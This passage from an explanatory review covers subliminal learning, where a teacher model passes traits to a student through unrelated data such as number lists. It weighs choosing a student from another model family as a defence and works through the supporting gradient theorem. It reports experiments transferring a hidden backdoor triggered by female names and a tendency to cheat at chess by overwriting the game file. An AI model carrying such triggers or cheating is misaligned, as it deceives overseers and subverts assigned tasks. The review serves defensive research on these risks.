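# Choosing a student from a different model family than its synthetic-data teacher

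## How a teacher's traits can reach a student, and why the student's family might matter

Much of the text used to train language models now comes from other language models. A developer who wants a model to reason through mathematics problems can have an existing model write out solutions and train the new model to reproduce them. The existing model is called the *teacher* and the new one the *student*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of how synthetic data can degrade models, defines this procedure, *distillation*, as training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs.

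A teacher can pass on more than the skill the developer is after, including its tone, the name it uses for itself, its political leanings, and perhaps a few habits that its makers regret. A *trait* is any such disposition that someone can measure, whether trivial (naming owls as a favourite animal) or serious (giving harmful advice). Developers mostly want the skill without the rest, and the obvious precaution is to filter the teacher's text. Experiments from 2025 suggested also picking a student unrelated to the teacher.

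### One dataset, from its questions to its students

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset for teaching models to reason. They compared 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of mathematics questions and 14 of science questions, and kept the few that worked best. They filtered the questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response, then sampled many answers to each one from a single teacher, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Each answer includes the long "thinking" text that precedes the solution. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the resulting 1.2 million examples and released the student as OpenThinker3-7B.

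The Allen Institute for AI then used the same data for Olmo 3, its own family of open models. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), when an answer was unfinished, the team had QwQ-32B write a new one with twice the length limit, and discarded the example if that one was unfinished too. For chat and safety prompts they used a different teacher, DeepSeek R1. They then filtered out truncated answers, heavy repetition, mentions of other model developers and of training cutoff dates, reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, and any response in which Chinese characters made up 5% or more of the text. Of the 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples, 1,160,972 remained after filtering, and nearly all of those removed had formatting faults. After some further selection and mixing with other sources, the smaller Olmo student trained twice on about 2.27 million examples.

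That student began as a *base model*: a network that has finished pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set. Here the set was text and nothing else, so at each position the student could only learn to raise the probability of the token that the teacher had actually written. In symbols, it minimises

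$$-\sum_n \log p_S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_n$ is the $n$-th token of the teacher's answer, $y_{<n}$ is everything before that token, and $p_S$ is the student's probability. Researchers call this training on *hard labels*, and a dataset of plain text allows no other kind.

Someone who can run the teacher can also use *soft labels*, which train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses Pythia-160M, a small open model, for most of its experiments. For that model, soft labels provide 50,304 probabilities at each position instead of a single token. Soft labels also require the two models' vocabularies to match, so when teacher and student come from different families, Tang and colleagues compute the loss only over the token IDs that stand for the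 same token in both vocabularies.

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a network, or it can change them under a restriction. The commonest restriction is *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set it out, LoRA limits the change in each weight matrix to a product

$$\Delta W = BA$$

of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank. Take a matrix of 256 rows and 256 columns. Free fine-tuning can adjust all 65,536 entries independently, whereas a rank-8 update has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and the whole change must lie along at most eight directions. LoRA is cheaper, and many experiments on trait transfer use it.

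Testing whether a trait has passed to a student requires a teacher with a known trait and a question that reveals it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the teacher an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald", withholds it from the student, and asks the student for its favourite colour after training. A rise in the probability of "emerald" suggests that the trait passed, but fine-tuning on almost anything shifts a model's answers somewhat. Tang and colleagues therefore also train a *control student*, with the same settings, on text from a teacher that lacks the trait, and count only the difference between the two students.

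### Three ways for a trait to travel

The simplest way for a teacher's trait to reach a student is for the training text to state it outright. If answers in the dataset include the sentence "I am Qwen, a model made by Alibaba," a student that learns to reproduce them will learn to introduce itself as Qwen. This is why the Olmo team filters its data for mentions of other developers, and *Olmo 3* notes that getting a model to identify itself correctly takes real work when so much of its data comes from other models. Still, a keyword search or a second model acting as judge can find most such statements.

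Filtering can also leave a faint trace of meaning, or *semantic signal*. Feng and colleagues examined a corpus in which a teacher, under a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, had answered ordinary requests unrelated to religion. The corpus's makers had removed every answer that their keyword rules or their judge caught referring to Catholicism, and the judge had been told the target and instructed to flag even subtle signs. About one row in two hundred still contained words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment". No single row reveals the teacher's preference, but someone who read thousands might detect the drift, and so might any model that has learned what those words are usually associated with.

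The third possibility is *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait from data with no evident connection to it. In a design from 2025 that Feng and colleagues restate, the experimenter instructs the teacher to love owls and asks it to continue a list of numbers (192, 437, 362, 144, 711). It answers 654, 823, 571, 298 and so on. The experimenter discards any completion that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format, and trains a student on the rest. No reader would find anything about owls in those lists. If the student still starts to favour owls, the teacher's instruction must have left some statistical pattern in the lists, called a *non-semantic signal*. According to Feng and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that preferences do pass through number lists, but largely only when teacher and student share a base model.

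It is hard to tell a faint semantic signal from a non-semantic one. A 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team on why filtering often works less well than hoped includes both among its possible explanations: very mild examples of a trait that slip past the filter, and subliminal learning from data that may be unrelated to the trait. Either could be at work even when a judge finds nothing in the text, because a semantic signal may be too faint to see in any one example but still add up over a million. Experimenters often use number lists because they leave much less room for meaning than ordinary prose does. A real dataset like the one Olmo learned from could carry traits in all of these ways at once.

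### What it means to share a starting point

Researchers usually cite *shared initialization* to explain why the student's model family could matter when the training data is lists of numbers, but they use that phrase for two different things.

Before pretraining, a developer fills a network's weights with random numbers. Two networks that start with the same numbers share an initialization in the literal sense, however they are trained afterward. This is easy to arrange in small networks. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) uses digit classifiers, which take little compute to train from scratch in pairs. Language models take more effort because every variant needs its own pretraining run. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new runs that extend Pythia, an open suite of models for research, to ten seeds at each of five model sizes. (A seed is the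 number that fixes a run's random choices.) Some of the 160-million-parameter variants start with identical weights but train on the text in a different order, so by the end of pretraining they are different models that share an initialization.

In most experiments on language models, the teacher and student start from the same *pretrained checkpoint*, the weights as they stand after pretraining. In Feng and colleagues' number experiments, for instance, both are usually Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is a stronger condition than starting from the same random weights, because the two models also share the changes that training has made to those weights.

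A *model family* is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, but you can tell very little about their weights from the name. Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M belong to the same suite, but as Tang and colleagues point out, they differ in the number of layers and the width of each layer. Some weights in one therefore have no counterpart in the other, so the two models cannot share initialization. Google DeepMind likewise describes two models in its Gemini family, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as having different initializations. Models with different names can also have closely related weights. OpenThinker3-7B, for example, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after some further training, though its name doesn't mention Qwen.

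| Teacher and student | Same random weights before pretraining | Same pretrained checkpoint | Same family name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | yes | yes |
| Two Pythia-160M runs that differ only in data order | yes | no | yes |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | no | no | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OpenThinker3-7B | yes | yes | no |
| QwQ-32B and Olmo 3 7B | no | no | no |

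So a rule about families is a proxy for whether the student and teacher share starting weights. It is convenient because anyone can read a model's name, while few people can trace its weights, but it can be wrong in both directions. Someone who follows it might reject Pythia-410M as a student for Pythia-160M, although the two share no starting weights, and might accept OpenThinker3-7B as a student for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although OpenThinker3-7B descends directly from that model.

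### The defence

The defence changes only the student, which starts from a base model of a different family than the teacher's. The developer keeps the same teacher, prompts, answers and any existing filter. Some other remedies instead alter the text, for example by having a second model rewrite the suspect answers.

Researchers already design experiments with a student from a different family to limit subliminal learning. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) tested whether a tendency to express distress would pass from one of Google's Gemma models to a student. He trained a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers, explaining that a student from a different family would "screen off subliminal learning, mostly". It is unclear how much subliminal learning he meant to allow for with "mostly".

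The defence is supposed to block only the non-semantic signal. The reasoning, which Tang and colleagues trace to the theory in the 2025 work, is that when two models start from the same weights, training one on the other's outputs tends to move it in the direction the other has already moved, even if the outputs are about something else. The odd regularities in an owl-loving teacher's numbers depend on how that network connects numbers with owls. Learning those numbers pushes a student with the same connections towards owls but, if the reasoning is right, pushes a student with different connections in some other direction.

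Choosing a student from a different family doesn't protect against a trait that the text states. A student of any family that trains on "I am Qwen" learns to say so. There is also little reason to expect protection from faint traces of meaning, because every competent model of English associates "reverence" with religion, whoever trained it. Distillation relies on the student learning from what the teacher's text means. The Allen Institute used QwQ-32B's answers because it expected an Olmo model to learn reasoning from them, and a student can learn whatever else the answers convey in the same way. A different family might conceivably weaken a semantic signal if the student's associations differ enough from the teacher's, but how much would depend on the trait.

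Olmo 3 satisfies the rule for the data discussed so far in this section, because QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 belong to different families from its own. But earlier in training, its base model learned from synthetic exercises on long documents, and the Allen Institute generated all of those with OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, a model from Olmo's own family.

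## Experiments with unrelated data when teacher and student share a base model and when they do not

### The 2025 experiment

The case for choosing a student from another family began with the owl experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The teacher's preferences passed to the student through lists of numbers, but largely only when the two models shared a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites the version of this work that *Nature* published in 2026.

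The teacher's preference for owls came from a system prompt, a standing instruction that a model reads before each request. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) quotes its opening: "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The student was a fresh copy of the same model without that prompt. The experimenters trained it on the filtered lists, asked for its favourite animal in 50 wordings that each called for a one-word answer, and counted how often it said "owl". According to Blank and colleagues, traits also passed through code and written-out reasoning, and from teachers that had learned their preference through fine-tuning instead of a prompt.

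*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably transferred preferences to GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Transfer was less reliable with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that they trained with rank-8 LoRA. It picked up preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes, but for none of the other animals they tried.

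Dubiński and colleagues mention a pair with different base models, a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student, in which the teacher's preference for owls did not pass to the student. On its own, this is weak evidence that the difference in base models prevented the transfer. Owls are not among the four animals that Qwen picked up from a Qwen teacher, so a Qwen student might not have acquired the preference from any teacher's numbers. The training method may also have differed. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes a model, so nobody outside the company can knowingly train a Qwen student with the method that worked for GPT-4.1. A cleaner test needs open models for both teacher and student.

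### Students from another family

Blank and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They instructed each model to love cats, dogs or tigers, had it write numbers, and trained the other model on those numbers. They then took 5,000 answers from each student. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal, before and after the student trained on the numbers.

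| Animal | Qwen student, OLMo teacher | Untrained Qwen | OLMo student, Qwen teacher | Untrained OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 5.2 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 11.9 |
| Tiger | 2.6 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 11.3 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that no transfer occurred. For comparison, when a Qwen student learned from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, it named cats in 67.7% of its answers, averaged over six runs.

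Four of the six cross-family students named the target animal less often than they had before training. This hints that training on number lists changes what a model says about animals, whatever the teacher's preference. Nief and colleagues saw a similar drop when the student and teacher were both Qwen. After training with a very large LoRA adapter on a cat-loving teacher's numbers, the student named cats about 1% of the time, down from 9.5%. The untrained rate differs between the two studies, so each figure is only comparable with its own baseline. These drops make the untrained model a doubtful baseline for measuring transfer. If a control student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with no favourite animal had named tigers 1% of the time, the 2.6% in the table would count as a small transfer. The results are compatible with effects of a point or two, and perhaps somewhat more where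 the baseline fell furthest, but not with anything like the 65-point rise between two copies of Qwen.

The rate rose in the other two cases, both with OLMo as the student. The rise for cats, from 1.5% to 1.7%, is small enough to be chance variation in the sampled answers. The rise for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%, is harder to interpret. The 95% interval for the 13.2% rate is 12.3% to 14.2%, just above the baseline, but it accounts only for chance in sampling answers from a single student. A second training run could easily give a different rate. Across the six runs with a shared base, the interval for the mean was 49.0% to 86.4%.

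Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters on the cat numbers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The changes from the untrained models ranged from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.7. Models of different sizes do not share a pretrained checkpoint, so this result is consistent with the idea that shared weights matter more than a shared family name. A developer worried about non-semantic signals might therefore gain nearly as much from using a different size of Qwen as from using another company's model, at least in this setting.

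A favourite animal is hard to measure because almost any training shifts it, so Dubiński and colleagues tested a skill instead. They fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 39,600 examples of counting how often a letter occurs in a string of unusual words, which raised its accuracy to 97.6%. They then had it answer ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling. They trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 11,000 of the remaining answers. Its accuracy at letter counting rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen stayed at 26.6%. When they restricted both the teacher's and the student's LoRA adapters to the attention layers (the parts of the network that move information between tokens), the student reached 59.8%.

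They then trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model from Nvidia, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for its control student and 9.8% before any training. Nemotron can learn the task, since direct training on letter counting took it to 80.9%. This null result is more persuasive than the ones for animals because it has a proper control student and ordinary fine-tuning barely changes the trait. It also suggests that the Qwen students did not learn letter counting from the meaning of the answers. The answers were English prose, so some trace of meaning could have survived the filter, but if that had taught letter counting, Nemotron should have learned at least a little too.

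Direct training on examples of counting letters shows that Nemotron can learn the task, but not that it could have learned it from unrelated answers by a *Nemotron* teacher. Without that comparison, some of the difference might arise because Nemotron is generally less able to learn from unrelated answers, whichever model wrote them.

Other experiments have found a little transfer between families. Feng and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write one million number sequences. They then trained two students on these sequences, one from the same Qwen model and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings, and the Llama student in a few percent. Before training, Llama had not named cats once in 1,000 answers, so its true starting rate was unlikely to be much above 0.3%, and sampling chance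 can't explain the rise.

Each setting had only one run, but runs on 200,000 of the sequences, with two seeds per student, showed the same gap between Qwen and Llama. The comparison is again with the untrained model, so the earlier worry applies in the other direction. Learning to write number lists might have made Llama's answers about animals more varied, which could produce a few "cat" answers without the teacher's influence. Training a Llama control student on a million neutral Qwen sequences would test this.

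According to Feng and colleagues, a paper that Schrodi and colleagues first released in 2025 also reported some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues describe these as a few modest cases that the researchers who found them did not study systematically. They have since found transfer between small models with different architectures.

The positive and negative results are more compatible than they might seem. The standard recipe in Blank and colleagues uses 10,000 examples, and the Nemotron student was trained on 11,000. The Llama student was trained on about a hundred times as many and still moved by only a few points. If cross-family transfer is real but that weak, experiments with 10,000 examples would probably miss it.

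### The dispute over LoRA and optimizers

Even two copies of the same model often fail to pass on a trait, and several groups have argued about why. The reason matters when choosing a student's family, because a recipe that blocks transfer between identical models would also produce a null result between unrelated ones. An experimenter who used that recipe could wrongly attribute the null result to the difference in family.

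Nief and colleagues conclude, as their title states, that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 sequences with adapters of many different ranks. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, where the student named cats in 39.0% of its answers, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model. The figure was 10.7% at rank 2 and 1.2% at rank 256. The best rank varied with the animal, but transfer usually peaked at an intermediate rank, and full fine-tuning produced none. They suggest that, at certain ranks, an adapter learns to reproduce the teacher's mix of digits in a way that also makes the student favor cats, whereas a student with more trainable parameters can learn the digits without the preference.

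The effect was also fragile to changes in the system prompt. Qwen's default system prompt tells the model that it is Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud created it. In one test, a student trained with that prompt and a rank-32 adapter named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt. With an empty prompt the figure fell to 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%, and with a prompt naming ChatGPT it was 19.9%. A developer who tested only with a different prompt from the one used in training could easily conclude that the student had learned nothing.

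Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. They also found that transfer depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients (the directions in which each weight should move to reduce the loss) into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also rescales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. In these experiments the preference transferred with Adam but not with SGD, even when the experimenters adjusted the learning rate so that both students fitted the numbers equally well.

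Their explanation is that a small share of the adapter's weights have very large gradients. Under SGD, those weights dominate each update, and the faint signal that carries the trait gets lost. To test this, they froze the tenth of the weights that Adam would have slowed down most and trained the rest at the same rate. The student then acquired the teacher's preference. This is good evidence for their explanation. It also suggests that Adam's constant adjustment is helpful but not necessary, and that any method that limits the effect of the few weights with very large gradients may work.

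Other results soon cast doubt on both conditions. Nief and colleagues themselves found that SGD worked about as well as Adam, although Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, got transfer with SGD and, separately, with full fine-tuning. Instead of giving the teacher an instruction, they added a trained vector to its internal activations, so the numbers it generated may simply carry a stronger signal. Tang and colleagues found transfer with SGD and full fine-tuning together in Pythia-160M, but only with a learning rate much higher than Adam's.

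Feng and colleagues' account explains most of these disagreements. They noticed that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. Small adapters need a much larger rate than big ones, so the lowest-rank adapters had barely changed. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the left side of the inverted U disappeared, and transfer fell steadily as the rank grew. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

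A low rank is a form of *regularization*, the general name for methods that limit how freely a model can change to fit its training data. People often use regularization to stop a model from learning things they don't want, so one might expect it to reduce transfer. Feng and colleagues argue that it does the opposite here. If they are right, other kinds of regularization should have the same effect as a low rank, and they tested this with penalties that shrink the adapter's weights after every training step. For each weight $\theta$ in the adapter, learning rate $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, the two main penalties are

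$$\text{L2:}\quad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

$$\text{L1:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(\theta)\,\max(|\theta|-\eta\lambda,\;0)$$

The L2 penalty shrinks every weight by the same proportion, while the L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each weight's size and sets the smallest weights to zero. In one set of runs on 10,000 sequences, a rank-128 student without a penalty never named cats. The same kind of student named them 80% of the time with a well-chosen L1 penalty and 78% of the time with L2. The adapters were the same size with and without a penalty, so the small number of adjustable weights in a low-rank adapter can't be the whole explanation.

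The number of unique sequences also mattered. With 500,000 of them, students at every rank acquired the preference strongly, as did a fully fine-tuned student. Repeating a small dataset was less effective. Feng and colleagues found that, at high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences (400,000 presentations) produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800 sequences (51,600 presentations).

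Feng and colleagues explain these results by how hard it is for a student to memorize its data. A model with plenty of freedom can memorize 10,000 sequences without learning anything general about the teacher that wrote them. Repeating those sequences doesn't make memorizing harder, but adding new ones does, until the easiest way to fit them all is to copy whatever produced them, in this case a version of the model with a preference for cats. Low ranks and penalties would push a student towards the same solution by making memorization hard from the start. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but Feng and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and they have no independent measure of how simple a trait is for a given model.

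Whether SGD transfers the preference also depends on the number of unique sequences. With a rank-8 adapter and 4,500 training steps, SGD transferred it from 100,000 unique sequences but not from 10,000 repeated ones, while Adam transferred it from both. The successful SGD run used a learning rate of 3, which is 15,000 times Adam's. So neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary, though both make transfer much easier to produce from a small dataset. Nief et al. and Blank et al. correctly described what tends to happen with 10,000 examples, but went too far in treating it as a general rule.

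For each rank, Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate where the student expressed the trait most strongly, excluding students whose answers had become incoherent. This makes their figures look more alarming than ordinary practice would. A developer who doesn't know that a trait is present would more likely choose the rate at which the student best predicts unseen text from the same source. When Feng and colleagues chose the rate that way, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to the student at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank. Their headline results are best read as showing how strongly a trait can pass to the student, which is more than it typically would.

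The 3% figure for full fine-tuning may not hold for large training runs, which often change all the weights but also use a lot of data. In one run with a million sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named the teacher's favourite animal, the owl, 86% of the time. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained on even more examples from its teachers, about 2.27 million. Those examples are far more varied than number lists, though, so the two cases may not be comparable.

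### What a failed transfer can rule out

Several failed transfers that seemed to be due to the model or the trait turned out to be due to the training recipe. Cloud and colleagues had found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer between two copies of Qwen. Feng and colleagues got it to transfer in both of their runs by using a rank-1 adapter and tuning the learning rate, though a preference for leopards, which had also failed to transfer before, still did not do so reliably. Blank and colleagues saw no preference for peacocks after two passes through the data but a clear one after ten.

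Results for whole models have also varied between experiments. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even when the teacher was another copy of Llama, but Blank and colleagues found that preferences for some animals did transfer in that model. Morgulis and Hewitt compared two ways of creating a biased teacher in four models, using nine animals and four seeds for each. Instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer only in Qwen. Adding a trained vector to the teacher's activations also produced it in DeepSeek, Llama and Phi models. Someone who had tested only instructions might have recommended Llama as a naturally resistant student.

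Llama's reputation complicates the best cross-family result. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the Llama student differed from the Qwen student both in having a different base from its teacher and in being a Llama model. If Llama is slow to pick up preferences from any model's numbers, some of the gap between a few percent and 57 to 80% is unrelated to whether the student and teacher share a base. The gap might be larger or smaller with another pair of models.

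Crossing the teachers and students would separate the two effects. Let $t(A \to B)$ be the rise in the trait when student $B$ trains on numbers from teacher $A$, measured against a control student. For Qwen ($Q$) and Llama ($L$), the quantity of interest is

$$\big[t(Q \to Q) + t(L \to L)\big] - \big[t(Q \to L) + t(L \to Q)\big].$$

Each teacher and each student appears once on each side of the minus sign. If the effects of teacher strength and student receptiveness simply add together, both cancel, leaving the benefit of sharing a base model. Blank and colleagues come closest to this design. They tested transfer between Qwen and OLMo in both directions, and in separate experiments found that some preferences pass from OLMo to OLMo. That makes it harder to attribute the null results to a student that cannot learn this way at all, though the missing control students remain a weakness.

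The way an experimenter asks about the trait can also hide it. Feng and colleagues noticed that many Qwen students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story or everyday advice. They recommend using both kinds of question, because the direct one can miss most of the transfer. The cross-family animal tests described above used only direct questions.

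The null results are still informative, because it would be odd if every cross-family test had happened to use an unsuitable recipe when the same recipes worked within a family. Trained on the same million sequences with the same settings, Qwen moved by more than 50 points and Llama by a few. In a properly controlled test with the same kind of data, Qwen learned to count letters and Nemotron did not. In the pairs tested so far, a shared base clearly makes transfer through unrelated data much stronger. The null results don't show that a different base eliminates transfer, and the Llama result suggests that some transfer remains, at least when there is enough data.

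How much a small remaining effect matters depends on the trait. A model that names a cat in one answer out of 30 harms nobody, but one that sabotages one task in 30 could do harm. It therefore matters whether traits like sabotage can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data at all.

### From favourite animals to hidden rules and cheating

A teacher can pass a conditional behaviour to a student through unrelated data when both are copies of the same model. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. This kind of rule, in which a trigger switches on a hidden behaviour, is called a *backdoor*. The students trained only on about 90,000 number sequences, with no names and no French, yet on average they answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training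 data. They answered in French to 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The students had learned the condition as well as the behaviour, and they also applied it to female names that the teacher had never seen in training.

Those students learned from soft labels, here the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. With hard labels, the only kind available in a published dataset of text, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million sequences, and the student's rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% at the end of training. Feng and colleagues repeated the soft-label experiment with adapters of different sizes. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at rank 1, and not at all under full fine-tuning. They suspect that a conditional rule requires a slightly more complicated change to the network than a favourite animal does, and that the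 smallest adapters can't make that change.

The chess experiment tested behaviour closer to what worries developers. A model played against a strong chess engine and could win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that records the position. Dubiński and colleagues steered a Qwen3.6-27B teacher until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Three students trained on the sequences, again with soft labels, tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games on average, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without this tendency. Each student played only 64 games, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

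The effect also occurs in models that handle images as well as text. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) trained teachers to prefer pictures of a particular animal and had them write numbers about images of geometric shapes. Students from the same base model then chose that animal more often than control students did, by up to about 10 percentage points.

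In all of these experiments, the teacher and student started from the same checkpoint. Dubiński and colleagues ran their cross-family test only on letter counting, so it remains open whether a student from another family would pick up even a trace of the backdoor or the cheating from the same numbers.

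## The gradient-step argument and its tests in small networks

The case for choosing a student from another family rests on a theorem as well as on experiments. Cloud and colleagues proved the theorem in the same work as the owl experiment, and it applies to students that begin with exactly the weights their teacher began with. As Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues restate it in *Learning Through Noise* (2026), one step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves such a student partly in the direction that the teacher moved. In rare cases the step is at right angles to that direction, but it never goes the opposite way. The theorem does not cover students that begin with different weights, so it does not prove that they are safe.

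### Why the first step follows the teacher

Suppose both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires a trait by moving to $\theta_0 + D$. The student will imitate some of the teacher's outputs, $z$, on some input. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of those outputs at $\theta_0$, a table with one row for each output and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes. If $D$ is small, the teacher's training has changed its outputs by about $JD$:

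$$z(\theta_0 + D) \approx z(\theta_0) + JD$$

The student, still at $\theta_0$, tries to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Its outputs are off by $JD$, and gradient descent sends that error back through the same Jacobian. With learning rate $\eta$, the student's first step is

$$s = \eta\, J^\top J D$$

The inner product of two directions is positive if they broadly agree and negative if they broadly disagree. For the student's step and the teacher's change, it is

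$$D \cdot s = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is a squared length, so it cannot be negative.

So far this concerns weights, not traits. To connect the two, suppose the teacher got its trait from a single small gradient step on some loss $L$, for example one that falls as the model names owls more often. Then $D = -\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ at $\theta_0$ and $\varepsilon$ is the teacher's learning rate. To first order, the student's step changes that loss by

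$$g \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert JD \rVert^2 \le 0$$

To first order, the student's step therefore can't make it worse at the teacher's task, even though the student has never seen that task. The inputs appear only through $J$, so the result holds for lists of numbers, random noise or anything else. It also holds for a batch of inputs, since an average of squared lengths can't be negative. However, the theorem gives no minimum for $\lVert JD \rVert^2$, so the guaranteed improvement could be too small to notice.

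### Three students with two weights each

In a simple example, a model has two weights and outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The teacher's weights start at $(0, 0)$ and move by $D = (1, 0.5)$. Students imitate the teacher on one input, $(1, 1)$, where its output is then 1.5. The Jacobian is $(1, 1)$ wherever a student starts. The table shows the results for students with three different starts and a learning rate of 1. The residual is the teacher's output minus the student's.

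| Student's start | Student's output | Residual | First step | Inner product with $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | −0.5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.75 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

The student that starts with the teacher's initial weights has an inner product of $1.5^2 = 2.25$, as the theorem requires. The student at $(2, 0)$ starts with a higher output than the teacher's, so imitating the teacher lowers both of the student's weights, although training raised both of the teacher's. The student at $(0, 0.5)$ also starts from different weights than the teacher, but it still moves in roughly the same direction as the teacher did.

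For a student that starts at $\theta_S$ in this linear model, the inner product is

$$\lVert JD \rVert^2 + (JD) \cdot J(\theta_0 - \theta_S)$$

The first term comes from the teacher's training. The second depends on how the student differed from the teacher before that training, and it can have either sign. Transfer is therefore not guaranteed when the two models start out different, but it is still possible. Showing that a trait won't pass between two unrelated models would take an experiment or a separate argument that the second term cancels the first.

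### After the first step

Real students take many steps. If $J$ stayed constant, the student's total movement would still agree with $D$ after any number of small steps. In a neural network, though, $J$ changes with the weights, so the agreement could disappear after the first step.

Researchers have mostly tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digit images, using a design that Cloud and colleagues introduced. The network has ten class outputs, one per digit, and a few auxiliary outputs that have no assigned meaning. The experimenter trains the teacher to recognize digits using only the class outputs, but this also changes the auxiliary outputs because both depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's original random weights and is trained to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of pure noise. Its training includes no digit images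 and none of the teacher's class outputs. The trait is digit recognition, and a student that has learned nothing scores about 10%.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this experiment with three auxiliary outputs and 100 random seeds. The students reached an average accuracy of 55.3%, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient the student followed with the gradient that would have improved its digit reading. The two agreed on 78.1% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.002. The agreement is therefore very weak, but it exceeds this crude benchmark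 and adds up over a few hundred steps because it mostly has the same sign.

They then removed the agreement. Whenever the student's gradient $g_d$ had a positive inner product with the digit-reading gradient $g_t$, they replaced it with

$$\tilde g_d = g_d - \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert^2}\, g_t$$

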